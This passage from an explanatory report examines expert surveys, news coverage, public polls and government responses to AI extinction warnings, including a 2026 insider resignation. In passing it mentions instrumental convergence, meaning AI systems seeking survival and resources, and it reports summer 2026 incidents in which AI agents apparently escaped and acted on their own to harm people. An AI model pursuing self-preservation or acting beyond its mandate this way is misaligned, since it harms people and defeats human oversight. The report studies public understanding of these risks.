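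Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that surviving and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He suggests that explaining such concepts would help. That may be true, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The most worried experts were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

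In this sample, people working in industry were the most likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, and safety researchers were by far the least likely. This counts against treating Coxon's colleagues as typical of the industry. But only about 18 of the 111 people sampled worked in industry, and not necessarily at companies building frontier AI.

The choice of experts can change the answer more than any new evidence has. At the Harvard event that used a version of AI Impacts' question, the audience's mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI describes them roughly as junior AI professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community.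 Their median forecasts of progress on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But they were self-selected, and a journalist who polled only people like them would find that extreme worry was normal.

AI researchers may not be the right experts either. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Somebody who builds language models may know little about pandemics, war or how governments respond to emergencies, all of which affect whether a dangerous AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters lack expertise in AI research. They have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

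### What do experts think about AI consciousness?

Specialists largely agree that the AI systems of a few years ago were not conscious, but they disagree much more about future systems. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% expected some future AI systems to be conscious, while only about 3% thought any system at the time was. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2024, a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

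These results are a better guide to LaMDA than to the models of late 2026. The 1% figure is two years old, and the same researchers expected the probability to rise quickly.

Expert agreement can also look broader than it is. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, "now or in the future", may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Someone certain that today's chatbots feel nothing could still agree with that. A headline saying that most AI experts think AI may deserve moral concern would be accurate, but many readers would assume it was about current systems such as ChatGPT.

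Surveys of specialists in AI minds have their own selection problem. These specialists know the subject unusually well, but people who think conscious machines are impossible rarely make a career of studying it. Respondents who agreed to be named in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, include the philosopher David Chalmers and Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute.

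### How much of the news is about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, provide the most useful count. They found the web addresses of 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained at least one of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a suitable rating for political bias. Paywalls and dead links prevented them from downloading most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

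The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that described negative effects of AI and to summarise each effect. This produced summaries of 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. GPT-4o classified 1,647 of the harms (3.45%) as existential, a category that covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

| Type of harm | Share of harm-reporting articles that mention it |
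|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Since most articles reported no harm at all, existential risk appeared in less than 3% of the full sample.

GPT-4o made mistakes, but they probably don't change the overall result. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 harms by hand and put 3.58% in the existential category. GPT-4o found 95% of these, although a quarter of the harms it labeled existential belonged in other categories. The instructions printed in the paper give the existential category the wrong definition, one about unequal access to AI, but the category's name was apparently enough for the model to apply it as the researchers intended.

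The count has other, more important limits. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "driverless car", and few people would expect an article about either to discuss extinction. Newspapers behind paywalls are mostly missing. A front-page investigation counts the same as a short item that nobody read. The data end almost two years before Coxon resigned, so they don't show how much coverage his warning received in September 2026.

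Within those limits, the result contradicts the idea that doomsday talk had taken over AI coverage. Allaham and colleagues conclude that existential risk was a small but not insignificant part of the news. It was more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1% of harm-reporting articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

Coverage became more anxious after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after the launch. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Language about danger appeared in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% afterwards, and the relative frequency of warnings tripled.

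The researchers also read 400 sentences that contained such language. Before ChatGPT's launch, about a third presented AI as the source of the danger, and afterwards about two-thirds did. Much of the increase concerned specific problems such as fraud, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to almost 30% of the sentences. These changes can't all be attributed to ChatGPT, because the second period ran to the end of May 2023, the month in which Geoffrey Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction.

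In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 24,827 news articles from 2018 to November 2023 and found that the tone was mostly neutral to positive, though more reserved in articles about regulation and security. Some of that optimism came directly from companies, since two press-release services, PR Newswire and Business Wire, supplied 12% of the articles.

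### Whose opinions get into the news?

A few people can account for much of what readers hear from experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and colleagues of 30 years of British and American coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Journalists also favoured experts from industry over academics, and only 6% of the experts were women. Reporting was concentrated too. In another study they cite, the journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets.

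When so few people speak for a field, their personal opinions can push *c* far from *s*. The three most-cited living AI scientists all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a reporter who calls the most eminent people will often reach somebody who is worried. In September 2026, Semafor ran *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Three scientists are a poor sample of a field with thousands of members, even though eminence is a sensible reason to quote someone.

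### Does the attention match the support?

Until October 2024, journalists divided their attention among AI's dangers in roughly the same way as AI researchers did. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals came seventh when the problems were ranked by extreme concern. News coverage also gave far more attention to social harms than to existential ones.

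Between 38% and 51% of researchers put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, but that doesn't mean the same share of articles should discuss it. A researcher may hold that view and still expect newspapers to write mainly about things that have happened. Newspapers have new deepfakes and job losses to report every week, whereas an extinction forecast may stay the same for years.

*c* and *s* are easier to compare within stories about extinction. Of the seven early reports on Coxon compared in the previous section, six named no expert who doubted that AI would kill everyone, so *c* for the worried side was close to 1 in that small sample. If the worried side means researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, *s* was between about 0.4 and 0.5 in 2023, and *c*/*s* was a little over 2. That is an imbalance, but much smaller than the 17 in the climate example. The ratio is far larger for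 the claim that extinction is likely within a few years, because far fewer experts believe that.

### Which claims were outliers?

A claim can reasonably be called an outlier if fewer than one in ten relevant experts would accept it. Many surveys publish only a median, so some of these judgments are based on how far a claim is from the median.

| Claim | Closest evidence of expert opinion | Outlier when made? |
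|---|---|---|
| LaMDA is sentient (Lemoine, 2022) | About 3% of philosophers thought any AI system of 2020 was conscious | Yes |
| There is a 15% chance that a current AI system is conscious (Kyle Fish, 2025) | AI researchers' median was 1% for 2024 | Probably |
| Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority (joint statement, 2023) | Most AI researchers gave extinction or similar at least a 5% chance | No |
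| The risk of extinction is at least 10%, with no deadline | Between 41% and 51% of AI researchers gave such an answer in 2023 | No |
| The risk is above 50% (Hinton, 2024) | At most 29% of AI researchers could have given 50% or more in 2023 | Unclear |
| The risk is above 10% within ten years (Hubinger, 2026) | The median expert in 2026 gave a lesser catastrophe 5% by 2050, even with rapid progress | Yes |
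| The risk is practically zero (LeCun) | Superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and 42% of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than 5% | No |

The 29% in the row on Hinton follows from the averages. Let *p* be the share of researchers who answered 50% or more. They add at least 50*p* to the mean. Since 47% of researchers answered 10% or more, the rest of that group adds at least 10(0.47 − *p*). The mean was 16.2, so

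50*p* + 10(0.47 − *p*) ≤ 16.2,

which gives *p* ≤ 0.29. The true share is probably well below that limit, but the averages alone can't show whether it was under one in ten.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was the least unusual of the warnings, because it set no probability or date. Many people who think extinction is unlikely would still want governments to prevent it. Some researchers presumably disagreed with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement was much closer to typical expert opinion than readers in May 2023 may have assumed from the word "extinction".

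Hubinger's figure is an outlier because of its deadline, which is ten years from his post, in 2036. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050 to an event that could kill only a tenth of humanity. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the ten-year deadline and attributed the estimate to an Anthropic safety researcher. A reader who remembered that many AI researchers give extinction a 10% chance could still have wrongly concluded that Hubinger's view was ordinary.

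Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years. Williams's estimate assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Even with those assumptions it would be an extreme outlier, and a report that omitted them would make it sound more extreme.

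Coxon's best-known claim, that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, is harder to classify. Many experts would accept that this is possible, but hardly any surveys suggest that they think it is likely. The claim is also about what his colleagues believe, which surveys of outside experts can't settle.

### Can balance be false when there is no consensus?

The usual test for false balance needs a dominant expert view, which exists for LaMDA but not for extinction.

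The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring the two sides together, with 22 participants who knew they disagreed. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An average of about 10% would not represent either group's view.

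Coverage can still misrepresent a divided field, but the test is how it compares with the whole spread of expert opinion. On the 2023 figures, roughly half the field is on each side of 10%, so a debate between a researcher who puts the risk at 15% and one who puts it at 2% would be fair, while one between Yampolskiy and LeCun would not. Equal time is therefore sometimes right for this subject, although it almost never is for the cause of global warming. Readers also need to know that the disagreement is genuine. In 2023, 55% of AI researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, even though most of them gave extinction at least a 5% chance.

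### Do insiders know something that surveys miss?

An outlier claim could still be the best-informed estimate available if the insiders making it have seen evidence that other experts have not. Companies have such evidence, including models they have not released. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of it. For example, some forecasters on the 2026 panel took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

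Suppose a well-informed outsider gives extinction within ten years a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. For private evidence to move an insider from that estimate to 10%, or 1 to 9, it would have to be 5.4 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. A shocking result in an internal test might be that strong, but Hubinger instead pointed to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. Other experts can assess that argument for themselves, so his higher figure seems to come mainly from how he judges it.

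There is one hint that working at these companies changes people's minds. Samuel Marks said that more senior AI developers worry more, whereas Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among AI researchers in general. If both are right, senior staff may be reacting to what they have seen. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company that talks about safety, and to rise there.

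Repeated surveys could help separate these explanations. The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* regularly answers new questions. If insiders are worried because of models the public has not seen, outside experts should become more worried once those models are released. If the outside experts' estimates don't change, the insiders' private evidence was probably not very strong.

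Lemoine's case doesn't need such a test. He had access to LaMDA when almost nobody outside Google did, but he published the conversation that had persuaded him, and other experts read it and were not convinced.

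## Do the warnings change what the public believes about AI danger?

Several studies find that people who read that AI might kill everyone become more worried about it, at least when researchers question them a few minutes later. It is much harder to tell whether the warnings changed national opinion. Most polls taken after Jacob Coxon's resignation used new questions, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones. Answers to the few repeated questions suggest that Americans had turned against AI well before September 2026.

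### What a warning does to its readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested the common complaint that doomsday coverage makes people care less about the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru had made a similar complaint about the fuss over whether LaMDA had feelings.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

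Headlines warning of an AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but no less worried about present harms. Even after reading them, people worried much more about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives.

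This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to readers' own worries. But survey respondents can worry about every danger at once, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Stories about extinction could still crowd other dangers out of the news and parliamentary debate. Weeks of coverage may also affect people differently from a few headlines.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, tested in April 2023 whether real news items changed people's beliefs about AI danger. It recruited 350 Americans online, split them into groups of 50, and gave each group a different article or video. Before and after seeing it, participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

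| Item | Participants who trusted the outlet | Rise in mean estimated probability | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | Over 80% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
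| Fox News article | 55% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets are more persuasive. The last column fits that conclusion, but each outlet's item was different, so the content could explain the differences instead. Even within *Time*, one article raised the mean estimate almost three times as much as the other. The author's pessimism doesn't explain this gap either, because Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the article with the smaller effect, is almost certain of catastrophe. In groups of 50, a few people switching to very high estimates can produce a gap that large.

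A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. Someone who answers questions about extinction, reads an article about AI and extinction, and then gets the same questions again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. A group that read about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have shown how many answers change without the AI article. The Observatory also measured only the immediate effect.

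*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has the same problems and a more unusual audience. It compares the answers of 89 people before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

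The audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the audience did not change their answer, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped because people chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the middle answer moved up one range.

Soares and Kestin also divided people by how much they already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are far too few to show that experts become less worried, but across the whole audience, those who already knew the arguments tended to change their estimates less. If the same is true of the public, each new warning should change fewer minds than the last.

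The event could count as distorting by the test set out earlier, because the audience moved further from AI researchers' mean answer of 16.2% to a similar question. But the researchers' figure may be the wrong standard, as Soares would argue. The audience was also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which makes a high estimate more reasonable.

None of these studies shows whether Coxon's resignation made his warning more persuasive. To test that, an experimenter would have to show randomly assigned groups the same warning and tell each group it came from a different speaker, such as a departing employee, a chief executive or a professor. Polls offer only a hint that people may distrust AI executives' motives in general and still believe that they are frightened. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or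 no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll that month, according to The Express Tribune, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe their warnings.

The experiments also measure the effect on people who definitely saw a warning. If an article raises its readers' estimates by nine points and a fifth of adults read it, the national average rises by less than two points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The rise may also fade, as the gains from accurate climate articles did in the panel experiment described earlier.

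### Polls that look like a change

Landymore wrote that most Americans are "now" terrified of AI, which implied that they had not been before. The article was about a single survey, Politico's poll, which cannot show a change by itself. There are plenty of earlier figures, but almost all are based on people's answers to a different question.

In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI. A few months later, Jain (2026) reported in *NEW POLL* on a survey for the magazine The Argument, which asked 3,008 registered voters how likely AI was to cause extinction. Both polls came before Coxon's warning.

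| When in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| March (YouGov) | They were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race | 41% |
| May and June (Jain) | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September (Politico) | There was at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September (Quinnipiac University Poll) | They were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

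The 27% and 73% figures measure different things, so a reporter who compared them would be wrong to write that fear of extinction had nearly tripled over the summer. Somebody who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it without thinking it likely. That person would be counted in the 73% but not the 27%, without having changed their mind.

Other pairs of polls asked different questions, so their results are weak evidence that the warnings backfired. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, compared with the 73% who were concerned about AI and human survival in September. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI, but Politico found only 48% in favour. The institute described a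 pause that would last until the technology was proved safe, whereas Politico contrasted a pause with the benefits of continuing.

Polls on whether people like AI can give very different results. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) describes an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in early March, in which 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that by July, 56% of the voters in a HarrisX poll had a favourable view and 36% an unfavourable one. Americans' opinion of AI probably did not improve that much between the two polls. The NBC figures leave 28% of voters on neither side and the HarrisX figures only 8%, so HarrisX may have given people less room to be neutral.

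News coverage also prompts new polls, because editors want a number for the story of the week. Questions written for that story often have no earlier results to compare with. On 10 September, days after Coxon's post, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether that possibility was realistic.

### The same question, asked twice

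Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable data on public opinion about AI over long periods are rare. One of the best series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

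YouGov's repeated question about whether AI will end the human race is closer to what Coxon warned about than several other poll questions, which measure general hostility to AI. Semafor reports one of these from Bentley University and Gallup, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) asked people whether they were angry about AI. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the earlier results for a question that Quinnipiac asked again after Coxon resigned.

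| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result | Insider warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) | Hinton, joint statement |
| Same question | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | Leike, Sharma |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) | Hinton, joint statement |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley and Gallup) | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) | Sharma |
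| Angry about AI (Rutgers University) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | Sharma, July letter |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Sharma |
| Same question | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | July letter, Coxon |

Rises in public concern about AI have mostly not coincided with the warnings. Concern that AI could end the human race was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, even though Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and the joint statement had been published in between. The April figure may have been unusually high because an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made news a few days earlier, but there is still no sign of a lasting increase. Hostility to AI then rose by around ten points on several measures in 2025 and early 2026. The best-known resignation in that period, Mrinank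 Sharma's, reached far fewer people than Coxon's.

Quinnipiac's last result is the closest to a direct test of Coxon's effect. If both polls had a typical margin of error of about three points, the true change between March and September was between a fall of six points and a rise of two. Coxon's post and the coverage that followed did not make many more Americans expect AI to harm their daily lives. They could still have made Americans more afraid of extinction, because a person can expect AI to be useful in daily life and still fear that it will eventually kill everyone.

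Some evidence suggests that public concern about AI is rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September. A rise at that point could reflect Coxon's warning or the security incidents of July and August. Two similar questions about speed suggest a modest change over the year. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports that 59% of voters told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in an October survey for the Associated Press said it was developing too fast. Different pollsters asked different groups, so the five-point difference may not be a real increase.

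### Why did only liberals move?

The national figures obscure a large shift among liberals. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. If a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, that rise alone would add about five points to the national figure.

Party politics can explain why only Democrats became more worried. Exposure to the warnings can't easily explain it, because Coxon, Hinton and the rest were in the news for everyone. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Donald Trump then returned to the presidency, promoted AI as a national priority and dismissed talk of extinction. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans feared that a technology would end humanity. In the YouGov survey of late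 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

People who know little about a technical subject often follow politicians they trust, so the effect of Coxon's warning may depend on who repeated it. Both senators who quickly took it up, Bernie Sanders and Chris Murphy, caucus with the Democrats. But the gap between the parties over AI risk had opened before September, so Coxon can't have created it. The gap is also smaller than talk of polarisation suggests. In Politico's poll, 60% of Donald Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

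Repeated surveys of the same people could settle more of this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, before the summer's incidents, and found that 42% expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, while 17% expected it to do good. It interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. Another round, with questions about which AI stories people had followed, could show whether those who heard about Coxon changed their views more than those who did not.

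### Expecting extinction, voting on prices

A warning can persuade people without leading them to act. In the survey for The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

By those figures, 27% of people expected AI to probably wipe out humanity, and 25% expected this without ranking AI among their top two issues, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether people wanted politicians to prioritize AI.

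The poll's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters who can list only two issues may easily choose the cost of living and health care, and the question about extinction gave no date. Someone who expects extinction in 2150 can sensibly vote on prices. Some people may also tick "likely" without much thought, and would not bet money on it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls did not reveal how much voters would punish Republicans for the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

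Many more people express concern about AI when a question doesn't make them choose between issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call everything important, so this doesn't measure agenda-setting. To find out whether Coxon's warning had that effect, pollsters would have to repeat The Argument's two-issue question, or a similar one, and compare the answers with those from before September.

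### Do people tune out talk of extinction?

Some campaigners who worry about AI think warning of extinction is a bad way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for organisations that try to influence public opinion and policy, so they care about what moves people to act, which is not the same as what leaves people well informed.

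They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and tend to dismiss messages that force them to. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario where AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And people remember and respond to things they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries that June, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change,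 mental health and unemployment as a problem.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it helped to mobilise the public against a danger most people had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Their answer is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from fear of death. If viewers were able to think about nuclear war because it felt real, then the main obstacle to warnings about AI is that extinction feels unreal, and events could change that.

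Participants in both the Zurich and Observatory experiments became more worried after reading frightening messages, which is further evidence against the idea that people simply reject them. In September 2026, Coxon's very blunt warning reached far more people than any carefully framed message about jobs. That doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, who had expected bold claims to catch attention before people dismissed them. Quinnipiac's repeated question showed no rise, which fits their prediction.

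Their evidence on priorities is stronger because The Argument's survey supports it. But both predate the security incidents of July and August 2026, so a message test from 2025 may already understate how people respond to warnings about losing control of AI.

### Jobs, electricity and escaped agents

ChatGPT probably caused much of the first wave of hostility towards AI. Before reading anything, 6.9% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI as a possible cause of human extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did so in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. The rise came before Hinton left Google and before the joint statement, and the Observatory thinks the surge of coverage about ChatGPT may have caused it. At least part of Pew's 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 probably also had little to do with insiders' warnings.

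Fear for jobs has grown more steadily. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. People can connect this worry to something they see or can picture. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he imagined self-driving trucks driving the motorway day and night.

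Beliefs about jobs may be exaggerated too. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, and Axios adds that research suggests a smaller share of job losses. But these numbers can both be right. Suppose AI has replaced only 3 in every 1,000 workers, and each respondent knows 100 workers chosen at random. The chance of knowing at least one who lost a job to AI is

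1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A quarter of young people could therefore truthfully report an event that is rare. A reader who took 27% as the share of people who had lost their jobs would be badly wrong.

Data centres gave people a more local reason to dislike AI. These buildings full of computers use a lot of electricity, and many Americans expect to pay for it. RealClearPolling described a poll in February 2026 in which over half of people were most worried about electricity as AI improves, with 29% choosing higher costs as their biggest concern and 24% choosing blackouts. Another 21% chose job losses. Opposition to data centres reached a majority that spring, and by October data centres had become a prominent issue in major midterm races.

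Data centres fit the timing of the rise in hostility much better than the warnings do. Someone facing a higher electricity bill has a reason to say that AI does more harm than good, even without having heard of Coxon or Hinton. The same person may then find an extinction warning more believable, or at least more welcome, because it condemns companies they already dislike. In that case, belief in the warning would be partly a result of the backlash. But data centres can't explain all of the public's concern, because they had barely entered national politics in 2023, when YouGov found that more than four in ten Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

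The effect of the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 is the hardest to separate from that of the warnings. The attacks came too late to explain the rise in hostility up to March, but they could explain much of the fear that pollsters recorded in September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is what the agents had appeared to do. Yet most wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and many were optimistic about scientific advances. Someone with those opinions in mid-September might have got them from Coxon, from reports of the attacks, or from reports that used one as evidence for the other.

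## Do the warnings change what governments do?

Governments leave better records than voters do, because bills have dates and officials give reasons for their decisions. These records can be used to check strong claims. For example, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) claims that Jacob Coxon's post got three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same bill, which a decade of hearings had not done. But Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced an AI safety bill together almost a year earlier, in September 2025.

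### Routes from a headline to a law

A politician may read a warning and act on it. Good evidence of this would be a new proposal made within days of the warning by a politician who had previously shown little interest in AI, and ideally private messages showing that the warning prompted it.

Politicians may instead respond to worried voters. If so, they would act after the polls change and favour the measures that voters want most, and those facing close elections would act first.

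Advocates who have already written a bill can also use the publicity to get it a hearing. The political scientist John Kingdon called such an opening a "policy window" in 1984. In these cases, the bill's number of sponsors or its chance of a vote changes after the warning.

A bill that passes after a warning might have passed anyway, so it is easier to use dates to rule out the warning as a cause than to show that it was one.

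### Hearings in Washington and a summit in Britain

In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the joint statement on extinction was published. On 16 May, two weeks before the statement, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Blumenthal, its chairman, said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and should not repeat that mistake. He also raised Altman's old remark about superhuman machines threatening humanity's existence, but suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

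At another hearing in July, Blumenthal said people kept telling him that AI was scary, and that a science fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. So voters had passed frightening ideas about AI on to him, though they could have got that image from films as easily as from Hinton. Congress passed no law on frontier AI that year, but its members introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

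In Britain the link to a warning is clearer. Soon after the joint statement appeared on 30 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak acknowledged that reports of existential risk would concern people and assured them that the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced an international AI Safety Summit. But the government had already promised £100 million for a task force on advanced AI in April, before Hinton left Google. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement and, according to his office, they discussed existential threats, so the companies could warn him without press coverage. The publicity probably had more effect on when Sunak announced the summit and how he presented it than on whether his government took up the subject.

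Three of the summit's four discussions of risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

Publicity is more likely to produce meetings, hearings and expert panels than laws, because laws need more people to agree. Sunak could call a summit on his own authority, but most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate. In Washington, the headlines about cold fusion likewise led to a scientific panel but no federal institute.

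### What was under way before Coxon spoke

In 2026, much of the activity that reporters later connected with Coxon had started before his post.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a 269-page draft AI law | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| June | An executive order creates a framework for government access to leading models before release | Voluntary |
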